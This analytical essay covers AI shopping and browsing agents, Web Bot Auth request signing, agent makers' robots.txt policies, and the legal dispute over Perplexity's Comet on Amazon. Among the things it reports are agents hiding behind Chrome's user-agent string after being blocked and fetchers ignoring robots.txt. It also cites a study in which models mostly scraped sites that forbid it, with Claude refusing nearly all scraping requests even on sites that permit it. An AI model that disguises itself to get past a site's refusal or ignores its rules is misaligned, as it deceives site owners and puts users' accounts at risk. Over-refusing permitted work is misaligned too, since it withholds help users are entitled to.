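An agent can identify itself without changing its user-agent string. In the request that Willison logged in August 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent used a Chrome user-agent string, and only the signature headers, which pointed to chatgpt.com, identified it. The signature was valid for an hour.

An agent can sign less than this, but it must sign at least the shop's domain and the Signature-Agent line. Anyone who obtains such a minimal signature can reuse it for any page on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The signature protects the body of a request, which carries the contents of a filled-in form, only if the agent also signs a checksum of the body. Otherwise, a relay handling the request could change an order for one pump into an order for ten without invalidating the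 signature.

A local agent could use Web Bot Auth too, but its maker would have to decide where to keep the private key. If Perplexity put one in every copy of Comet, any user could extract it and sign requests as Perplexity. Perplexity's servers could instead sign each request and send the signature with the instructions they already send to the assistant. But Perplexity's defence in court is that only the customer visits Amazon, which might be harder to argue if Perplexity had signed every request. A separate key for each customer would avoid this, but sites could use it to track people, and Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individuals.

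### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the stated address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

In practice a site can often work out who operates an agent. The fixed path is reserved for whoever controls the domain, so that party is responsible for the keys published there. A shop can attribute a signature from chatgpt.com to OpenAI because it knows OpenAI owns that domain. A signature from an unfamiliar domain only lets the shop recognise the same agent next time. If the agent behaves badly, its operator can abandon the domain and start again with another, and the protocol is not designed to prevent this.

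The signature also doesn't show that a customer gave the order. The draft doesn't cover user authentication or delegation, meaning proof that one party has authorised another to act for it. A shop that receives a signed order for a pump knows which agent sent it and, from the login cookie, whose account the agent is using. But it has to rely on the agent company's claim that the account's owner asked for the pump. A signature also doesn't give the agent permission to use the site, because the shop can still refuse an agent it has identified.

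Cloudflare rents out browsers through a service called Browser Run and signs their requests. According to Cloudflare's *Automatic request headers*, a valid signature proves that a request came from Browser Run. But most customers can set the user-agent string to whatever they like, so a site may not learn whose agent sent the request. A second signature would help. In an example from Meunier and Major, an agent signs a request and the remote browser then adds a signature that covers the agent's. If the requests sent through BrowserBase in August 2025 had carried both signatures, Cloudflare could have counted Perplexity's requests separately from those of other customers, and the two companies would have had much less to dispute.

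Agents that don't want to be recognised can leave out the signature. As Meunier and Major stress, a site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either. A shop that refused every unsigned request would turn away nearly all its human customers.

### The standard in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group. The group was supposed to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, but Meunier and Major's text became an official working-group document only on 1 September, and this version expires on 5 March 2027. The format has changed since ChatGPT agent's request of 2025, which gave its address without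 the label "sig1", and some software still sends the older form.

Google is testing the scheme on a subset of Google-Agent's requests, which it signs using the address agent.bot.goog, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. For now, a missing signature doesn't prove that a supposed Google-Agent is an impostor, and Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings as well. It also suggests that sites that need to respond quickly deliver the page first, check the signature afterwards and hold a failure against the sender's later requests. That is reasonable for a product page but would be a poor way to handle an order.

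### What the agent makers promise

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Meta each give a name to the software that fetches pages for their users, but only Anthropic promises that its fetcher, Claude-User, will obey robots.txt. Anthropic also says that it will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs on the sites it crawls. These promises cover its crawlers and fetchers. Anthropic has a separate policy for Claude-Agent, its name for the browsers it hosts so that Claude can complete tasks. These include Claude Duet's browser, which according to Fingerprint sends a distinct user-agent string from published addresses but does not sign its requests.

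According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Bots Make Robots.txt Decisions More Granular*, Perplexity holds that robots.txt generally doesn't apply to Perplexity-User. Meta's Meta-ExternalFetcher retrieves single links at a user's request, but Fingerprint's *Detectable AI Assistant Bots* says it also helps Meta evaluate and improve its AI agents, and that it may bypass robots.txt. The usual justification for bypassing robots.txt, that a user asked for the page, doesn't cover visits Meta makes to improve its own product.

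| Company | Fetcher | Fetcher and robots.txt | Browser agent | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User, with a published address list | Rules "may not apply" (OpenAI) | ChatGPT agent signed its requests while using Chrome's string (Willison) | Fetcher July 2026, agent August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude-User, with a published address list | Obeys it (Anthropic) | Claude Duet uses its own string and published addresses, without a signature (Fingerprint) | November 2026 |
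| Google | Several named fetchers, with published address lists | Generally ignores it (Google) | Google-Agent uses its own name and published addresses, and signs some requests (Google) | Google-Agent since March 2026, signing instructions since May 2026 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User, with a published address range | Generally ignores it (Search Engine Journal) | Comet uses Chrome's string and does not identify itself | Fetcher February 2026, Comet August 2026 |
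| Meta | Meta-ExternalFetcher | May bypass it (Fingerprint) | Muse does not identify itself, according to Amazon | Fetcher undated, Muse September 2026 |

Most of these policies are less than a year old. OpenAI withdrew its promise about ChatGPT-User in December 2025. Anthropic's documentation mentioned only one bot until February 2026, when the company listed its training crawler, search crawler and fetcher separately. Google's *Changelog* dates Google-Agent to 20 March 2026 and the instructions for checking its signatures to 4 May. On 30 October, Anthropic began to recognise a new machine-readable signal that lets a site refuse AI training in general, although a robots.txt rule that names Anthropic's training crawler takes priority.

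Separate names for crawlers let sites choose which ones to admit, and many seem to do so. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of 66.7 billion bot requests by the web host Hostinger, in which the share of sampled sites reached by OpenAI's search crawler rose from 4.7% to more than 55%, while the share reached by its training crawler fell from 84% to 12%. The magazine concludes that sites are admitting bots that may bring them visitors and blocking those that collect training data. If a site admits both crawlers, however, OpenAI may use a single visit for both search and training.

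Counts of violations differ because the policies differ. Search Engine Journal reports that TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, treats every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, regardless of the operator's policy. Such a count includes visits that OpenAI has publicly said ChatGPT-User may make.

### What sites demand by contract

Amazon's Conditions of Use bar agents from customers' accounts even if they identify themselves, and eBay's user agreement bans buying agents that eBay has not approved. Amazon also requires agents to name themselves in the user-agent string, which is the weakest form of identification. An agent that used Chrome's string and signed every request, as ChatGPT agent did in 2025, would apparently break this rule, even though Amazon could identify it more reliably than an agent that only put its name in the string.

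These terms bind the people who accept them, mostly customers that a shop has little wish to punish. The company that makes the agent usually hasn't accepted them.

Besides employees who test an agent in their own accounts, the exceptions include whoever opened the Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed in 2024, who must have accepted Amazon's terms. If an agent opens an account for its user and ticks the box to accept the terms, they presumably bind the user, not the agent's maker.

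A site's terms are hardest to enforce on public pages. Someone who reads a product page without an account may never have seen the terms, let alone agreed to them, and courts generally want some sign of agreement before they enforce a contract. This matters less for buying agents, which need an account to place most orders, than for software that only reads pages. If a company hasn't agreed to the terms, the site has to rely on other legal grounds against it, such as a claim that it induced customers to break their contracts.

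### Licensed routes

Agent makers can avoid these problems by getting permission first. Claude Duet can connect to more than 6,000 outside apps, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet*. These connections normally use a programming interface, which an app's maker provides for other companies' software. The maker can then see which software is connecting and limit what it does. Where a site has no such connection, Claude Duet opens its own browser, Fingerprint reports. Muse works similarly. These agents therefore use the browser on sites that have made no agreement, including some that chose not to.

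Payment companies offer another licensed route. Claude Duet can pay through Stripe's Link or Shopify's Shop Pay, and the user must approve each purchase. This gives the agent a safe way to pay, but the shop may not have agreed to anything. Fingerprint notes that in payment checks the agent looks like an ordinary customer with a one-time card. Shopify also runs the software behind many online shops, so an agreement with Shopify could in principle include those shops' consent. Link can't provide that consent for a shop that merely accepts cards.

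No payment company can license access to Amazon's store. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has indicated on earnings calls that Amazon is talking to other companies that want to run shopping agents, according to The Indian Express. In a negotiated deal, Amazon could decide what an agent sees and whether it must show its user sponsored products. Amazon would not have that influence under a general rule that any well-behaved agent could satisfy. Such deals also favour large companies, because a small developer can hardly negotiate with every shop its users might visit.

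### The objection that registration creates gatekeepers

Web Bot Auth was meant to spare small developers those negotiations, but its critics fear that it will give the same power to the companies that check the signatures. A signature is useful only if sites act on it, and many sites leave that decision to the company that runs their firewall. A shop will recognise a signature from chatgpt.com, but a student who signs requests from a home-made agent proves only that she controls an unfamiliar domain. If Cloudflare doesn't recognise that domain, her agent may remain blocked from a large part of the web.

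Checking signatures also takes enough work to push sites towards the big providers. The site has to fetch a key file from an address that a stranger chose. An attacker could point it to a very large file or to a machine on the site's internal network, so the site needs limits on file size and waiting time, and a list of addresses it will never contact. Google's first suggestion to site owners is to use a provider that supports the protocol and is likely to verify the signatures automatically.

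The student also has a privacy problem. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person can identify that person wherever the agent goes. Someone who writes an agent for her own use has no company to represent. Meunier and Major accept that developers who want their agents to stay anonymous should not use the protocol.

Cloudflare's side has a good reply about the protocol itself, which lets anyone with a domain publish a key without applying to Cloudflare or making arrangements with each site beforehand. Meunier and Major designed the scheme so that small operators could use it too, and a key costs them much less than a dedicated block of IP addresses. A separate IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a common format in which agents describe themselves. Its contributors include an Amazon engineer, according to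 *web-bot-auth*. Several organisations could then keep competing lists, and a site would not have to depend on Cloudflare's. The IETF group's planners shared the critics' worry and wanted the design to avoid new choke points for software other than browsers.

The reply is much weaker on whether sites will admit agents that identify themselves. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category of "signed agents" for software that acts for individual users rather than for one company. But Cloudflare still blocks agents by default on some pages with advertisements, and a valid signature alone does not oblige a site to make an exception. The protocol also gives sites no way to tell one another how an agent has behaved. A company that sees traffic to millions of sites can gather that information itself, as Cloudflare plans to do with its trust bands, and new agents will depend on that company's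 judgement.

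## Whether a user's agent inherits the user's right of access

A signature can show a shop whose agent is visiting, but the shop's owner still has to decide whether to serve it. The two sides disagree about whether she has a choice. The agent companies reason from the user's own right of access:

1. The user may visit the site.
2. Her agent does only what she asks.
3. So the agent may do on the site whatever she may do there.

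The sites reason from ownership:

1. The site is private property.
2. Its owner gave permission to a person, on terms.
3. So the owner may refuse a substitute, including a piece of software.

These conclusions conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuits. A woman may send her brother to collect her shopping, and the shop may still bar him, perhaps because he has stolen from it. Her permission lets him act for her, but it doesn't oblige the shop to deal with him. Many sites could accept the companies' argument if it shows only that a user does nothing wrong by sending an agent. But the companies need to show that the site has no right to turn the agent away, and that requires another premise.

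Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that a private company with power over other people's lawful conduct may restrict that conduct only when it needs to, and in the least restrictive way that works. A site would then need evidence of a concrete risk before it blocked a user's agent. This argument is more convincing for Amazon, which has a good deal of power over how people shop, than for a hobby forum with 300 members, which has power over hardly anyone. It is difficult to see why the forum's owner should have to justify keeping software out.

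### Browsers, ad blockers, screen readers and assistants

The companies most often compare an agent to a browser. Pattison and colleagues argue that a site should not make access depend on which browser a person uses, and that an agent is just another means of exercising a right the user already has. The comparison fits well when an agent fetches one page and reads it out, but less well as the agent makes more of the decisions. Safari displays a page of kettles and leaves the choice to the user, while an agent picks the kettle, using a model that its maker trained or chose.

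An ad blocker, like an agent, costs the site advertising income, and US law lets people use one. Pattison and colleagues conclude that lost advertising is probably not a good enough reason to ban agents. But the comparison gives more support to a user's freedom to run an agent than to a site's duty to admit it. Many news sites detect ad blockers and ask readers to switch them off before showing an article, and few people think readers who keep them on have a right to the article. An ad blocker also only changes how a page appears on the reader's computer, whereas an agent sends clicks and orders to the site.

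The screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind users, is the most sympathetic comparison. McSherry and colleagues were right to worry about a legal rule broad enough to cover it. But a screen reader, unlike a shopping agent, leaves every choice to its user, so a shop could easily write a rule that covered shopping agents but not screen readers.

A human assistant is the closest match to a browser agent, because both interpret vague requests and make choices. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient. In their view, blocking that person stops the patient from exercising their own authority. The example is persuasive because the patient may have no other way to decide, but most shoppers could make the purchase themselves.

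Companies often forbid customers to pass their access to another person. Pattison and colleagues reply that the other person might otherwise have paid for that access, whereas an AI agent was never a potential customer. This is true of the software but not of the company that makes it. Perplexity at first sold Comet by subscription, and a company whose agent acts as an intermediary between a shop and its customers gains influence over what they buy.

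The company's role also undermines the comparison with an assistant. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises a forthcoming article by the law professor Christina Lee, who calls developers "shadow principals" because they exert a persistent, hidden influence over agents that supposedly work for someone else. She argues that agency law has no category for them, so courts have no clear basis for imposing some of the duties that would protect users and third parties.

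Desai (2026) is more optimistic about the differences between software and people. He argues that modern software engineering, especially the division of work between a user's program and a server, can restrain an agent in ways arguably stronger than those the law uses to discipline a human. For example, a server could refuse any order over $100, whereas a human assistant who overspends gets into trouble only afterwards. But a shop can set such a limit for agents only if it can recognise them.

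### Whose errand the agent is running

All four comparisons depend on the premise that the agent does only what the user asks. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* proposes turning that premise into a legal test. Courts would presume that an agent's maker inherits the user's permission, wherever the agent runs, until the site shows that the maker used a particular visit for its own ends. The idea comes from an old distinction in agency law between a servant on his master's errand and one on a frolic of his own. An agent that buys a kettle is on the user's errand, but if its maker also used the visit to copy the shop's prices for a commercial database, the maker would lose the user's permission.

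This seems a better test than the location of the browser, which can change without any change in what the user asked for. Its weakness is that the site never sees the user's instruction. Wu accepts this but says the site can examine the requests it receives and obtain the rest from the company during a lawsuit. Amazon can afford a lawsuit, but a small stationery shop probably can't.

Courts disagree about a similar test in California's privacy law. Some treat a vendor that records a conversation as an extension of its customer if the vendor doesn't use the recording for its own purposes. Others require that the vendor be unable to do so. Few agent companies would pass the stricter test, because most could use the pages that reach their servers for their own purposes.

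### Delivery apps, borrowed keys and tickets

The sites' argument starts from ownership, and some legal writers would give a website's owner the same right to exclude visitors as the owner of a physical object. Ownership matters, but a shop is private property too, and once its owner has opened it to the public, the law limits her reasons for refusing people. She can usually still ban cameras, though, and software may be more like a camera than a customer.

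Amazon's comparison with food delivery apps fits its own Buy For Me, which displays other shops' goods to Amazon's customers, much better than it fits Comet. Most people would probably side with a restaurant that declined to join a delivery app, because the app can advertise the menu to strangers, show the wrong prices and get the kitchen blamed for cold food. An agent in a customer's own account does much less. It is more like a neighbour who picks up the customer's takeaway, and restaurants don't usually ask who is collecting.

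At the appeal hearing, Judge Tung raised the comparison of a tenant who lends her key to someone the landlord has banned. With Comet on a desktop computer, the user arguably never hands over the key, because the login stays on her machine and she can watch what happens. The comparison fits Muse better, because Meta's servers hold the login. It is also persuasive partly because it assumes the landlord had a good reason for the ban. It would be less persuasive if the landlord banned every tenant's cleaner while selling his own cleaning service.

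A non-transferable ticket makes sense when the price depends on who uses it. An airline that sells discounted seats to named passengers would lose money if they could resell them. An agent shopping for an account holder causes no similar loss, because the account holder still receives what it buys. Sites have a stronger case with newspaper archives. A publisher prices a subscription on the assumption that one person can read only so much, and that assumption fails if an agent reads the whole archive overnight, even at a subscriber's request.

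### Identification, refusal and disguise

The companies disagree about whether an agent must identify itself as an agent, whether a site may refuse it, and whether it may disguise itself after a refusal, but they often treat these as a single question about access when they argue.

Pattison and colleagues want agents to have wide access but also to identify themselves, because a site can't respect a user's choice of agent if it can't distinguish that agent from a thief with her password. They see a difficulty with pages that anyone may read anonymously, and suggest that an agent there could show that a user has authorised it without revealing which user. They also want sites to disclose which agents they block and why, since a user who doesn't know that a site is obstructing her agent may conclude that the agent works badly.

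Sites often communicate their scraping prohibitions poorly. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) classified the policies of 1,895 popular English-language websites and found that 1,626 prohibited scraping. Of those, 1,024 did so only in their terms of service, so an agent that checked robots.txt would have found no prohibition there.

Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as possible grounds for refusing an agent. They also accept that places meant for humans, such as support groups, may refuse agents. They reject refusals that protect a site's competitive position or make it harder for customers to leave with their data.

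A draft US bill would turn a similar position into law. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a user could appoint an agent registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Large platforms would have to give the agent access on the same terms as the user. They could refuse an agent that was unregistered, that repeatedly engaged in fraud or malicious activity, or whose user had withdrawn consent. They could also refuse an agent that failed a published privacy or security standard, but they would have to report the reason publicly. The agent's maker would then have 14 days (a provisional figure) to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC.

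The bill would not clearly settle the argument over Comet. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate "door" and does not address those that control a user's browser and act "as" the user, as desktop Comet does. A court might still decide that the bill excluded Comet from large platforms, because only registered agents could act for users there.

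Wu argues that even disguising an agent does not amount to hacking. In his view, Amazon's technical block in August 2025 did not close the gate on users, whose logins still worked. It rejected only their choice of software, a restriction he regards as a contract term "dressed in code". The argument is tenable because the Supreme Court has left open whether such limits count as gates under the CFAA.

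However, it fits badly with the rest of his case. Wu says sites can protect themselves without anti-hacking law by blocking automated traffic and closing the accounts of users who break their terms. Both remedies require the site to recognize which visits come from an agent, and disguise prevents that. If agents are free to disguise themselves, sites have little right to refuse them.

| Position | Must the agent identify itself? | May the site refuse it? | May it continue in disguise? |
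|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes, at Amazon's discretion | No |
| Perplexity | No | Not if the user chose the agent | No stated rule, but Comet did so, according to Amazon |
| Pattison and colleagues | Yes, though it need not always name the user | Only for a concrete risk, by the least restrictive means | No, by implication |
| Wu | Anti-hacking law should not require it | Yes, through contracts and technical blocks | It is not hacking while the agent serves the user |
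| Draft AI AGENT Act | Yes, through registration | Only on listed grounds | Not addressed |

Other combinations of views are reasonable too. Someone might think that a shop may refuse agents for any reason, but that an agent need not identify itself until the shop asks, just as a shopper need not volunteer that she works for a rival store. Someone else might think Amazon's refusal is unjustified and still object to an agent disguising itself, because the user can complain, buy elsewhere or press for a change in the law.

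### Load, account security and advertising

Agents can be expensive for websites to serve. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. They give no measurements, and they say that crawlers gathering training data still cause most of the load. US courts have sometimes treated load as an injury to property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a crawler that produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a man who sent mass emails to its employees, because the emails had not impaired the company's servers.

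Server load is a good reason to limit the number of requests, but a weak reason to exclude an agent that opens eight pages and buys one item. The draft bill would let platforms set reasonable traffic thresholds and charge agents that exceed them, and it gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.

Account security is a stronger argument for the sites, because prompt injection could make an agent act against the customer whose account it is using. The risk varies with the task, though, so a shop that could recognise agents might let them fill a basket but not place the order.

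CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports on a proposed class action that two users, Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, filed against Perplexity in San Francisco on 27 November 2026. They allege that Comet uses built-in extensions to collect the addresses of the websites people visit, even after users turn off the tracking feature, and that Perplexity uses the data to benefit its AI assistant. Libiran had used Comet for banking and Martin had used it to research a child custody case. Both had also looked up medical conditions.

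The plaintiffs accuse Perplexity of breaking the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act and several California privacy laws. They want an injunction, and damages for every US user who turned the setting off and did not open the assistant. Perplexity did not immediately respond to CNA's request for comment.

If the allegations are true, they undermine the premise that the software does only what the user asks. Someone who has refused data collection and hasn't opened the assistant hasn't asked it to do anything. But the case, as CNA describes it, concerns browsing records, not anything the assistant did in an online shop. The people harmed would be Comet's users, and privacy law gives them a remedy without giving Amazon the power to block agents. The suit would give shops a reason to doubt Perplexity's assurances, but whether to admit agents in general is a much broader question.

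A publisher such as a newspaper may have no other income from a reader whose agent skips the ads. A shop such as Amazon also loses some advertising income, but it still sells the user a product.

Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will eventually make small payments for what they read, and point to the licences that publishers have already sold to AI companies. This solution is attractive, but it depends on publishers' power to refuse agents, which Pattison and colleagues want to restrict. Without that power, publishers would have very little leverage to negotiate a fee.

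### Competition, disabled users and research

A site's reasons for refusing agents deserve more suspicion when it sells its own agent. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, notes that Amazon has repeatedly changed its robots.txt file to keep out AI crawlers and agents. He also reports that the European Commission has opened an antitrust investigation into Meta over WhatsApp rules that restrict other companies' chatbots. Meta has since sent Muse into Amazon's store against Amazon's wishes, so its position on access seems to depend on whether the service belongs to Meta.

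US antitrust law offers agent companies limited help, because companies have no general duty to assist their competitors, as Pattison and colleagues acknowledge. The draft bill would create such a duty for large platforms that run their own agents, requiring them to give other companies' agents functionally equivalent access. This seems a sensible limit on the right to refuse, because it would address Amazon's conflict of interest without affecting the many sites that have no agent of their own.

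Disabled users have perhaps the best individual claim to an agent. If a shop blocks their agent, most customers can use the site themselves, but someone who can't control a mouse or keyboard may be unable to. For her, software that acts on the page may be as necessary as software that reads it aloud is to a blind customer. A shop that refuses agents should at least offer her another way to buy. If shops exempted only disabled users' agents, an agent that identified itself would reveal that its user was disabled. Admitting agents more generally would avoid this.

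Some research and journalism depends on disguise, which complicates the case against it. McSherry and colleagues cite a study in which automated enquiries to Airbnb hosts from guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to succeed than identical ones from guests with distinctively white names. They also cite ProPublica reporters who used software to simulate an Amazon customer without Prime and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. The ACLU describes researchers who wanted to create fictitious profiles to test housing and job sites for discrimination. Such tests would be nearly worthless if the software identified itself, because the people or companies being tested could behave better during the test.

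These examples support an exception for research, such as the legal safe harbour that the Knight Institute has proposed for public-interest studies that preserve privacy. A researcher needs the disguise to find out how the site treats ordinary visitors. The examples give little support for letting a shopping agent disguise itself, because a customer can buy something without deceiving anyone.

### Buying a kettle from a shop that refuses agents

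Suppose a user tells her agent to buy a kettle from a shop where she has an account. The agent finds a notice on the shop's website banning AI agents. She probably didn't know about the notice when she gave the instruction, so her request doesn't settle what the agent should do.

The agent could stop and tell her. She would lose a few minutes, but she would learn the shop's policy and could ask the agent to look elsewhere. Telling her also protects her if the notice is fake. A dishonest seller could put "agents must leave this page" into a product description to keep agents away from a cheaper rival, and she is better able than the agent to notice that this is odd.

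The agent could instead hand control back to the user, leaving the page open so that she can choose and pay by hand. With a local agent, this makes her an ordinary customer again, provided the agent stops completely. If it keeps reading her screen and suggesting what to click, the shop might reasonably say that the agent is still there. With a server-run agent, the requests would still come from the company's machine even while she typed, so she would do better to open the shop in her own browser.

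Or the agent could ignore the notice and continue while identifying itself as Chrome. The user would get her kettle with no effort, but at a risk she hadn't agreed to take. The shop could close her account, with its order history and any gift card balance, for something she didn't know her agent had done. Pattison and colleagues report that Nikita Bier, who runs product at X, threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access, but Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed any Comet user's account.

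AI companies' published guidelines for their models favour stopping or handing over to the user. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both tell models to treat instructions found on a web page as information, not as orders. This protects users against hidden instructions. It also means that a shop's notice doesn't bind the model simply by being there, though it is still information about what the owner wants. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude not to deceive third parties on a user's behalf, and to report that it can't complete a task rather than get round a safeguard. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to obey the law and to stay within the scope of action the user has agreed to. Disguising the agent so that it can continue is hard to reconcile with either document, particularly if the agent hasn't asked the user.

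Models don't reliably comply when a site prohibits scraping. Imperial and colleagues gave six models from late 2025 and early 2026 a tool for fetching web pages and told them to scrape the landing pages of sites that prohibited it. When the instructions didn't mention the rules, five of the six models complied with the prohibition in fewer than 5% of cases, and the sixth, Grok, in 11%. Including links to the rules helped surprisingly little. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, but refrained from scraping in only 14% of cases. In about 70% of the violations that a model explained, it said that robots.txt allowed the visit and disregarded the terms of service.

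The models complied much more often when the researchers pasted the rules into the prompt. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than 70% of cases. A notice that an agent can't miss may therefore work better than a clause in the terms, although in the experiment the text came from the user, not the site.

The user might also tell the agent to ignore the notice. When the researchers told the models to ignore a site's rules, four of the six complied with the prohibition less than 12% of the time. Claude refused 99.7% of requests on sites that prohibited scraping and 98.5% on sites that didn't, so it was apparently reacting to the instruction without checking the rules. In a simpler version of the task with no mention of the rules, human participants declined to scrape 49% of the sites that prohibited it and 39% of those that didn't.

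The experiment concerned scraping, and it counted a single visit to a landing page as a violation even where a court might find that the site's terms weren't binding. It provides little evidence of how often agents would buy from a shop that had refused them access. It does suggest that a shop can't rely on the model to detect and follow its rules.

The model also does not usually decide how the agent identifies itself to websites. The product's engineers choose the user-agent string that the browser sends, and the model may not have access to its contents. Perplexity had set Comet to send Chrome's string before any customer asked it to buy anything, so Comet would still have identified itself to Amazon as Chrome however scrupulously the model behaved from then on.
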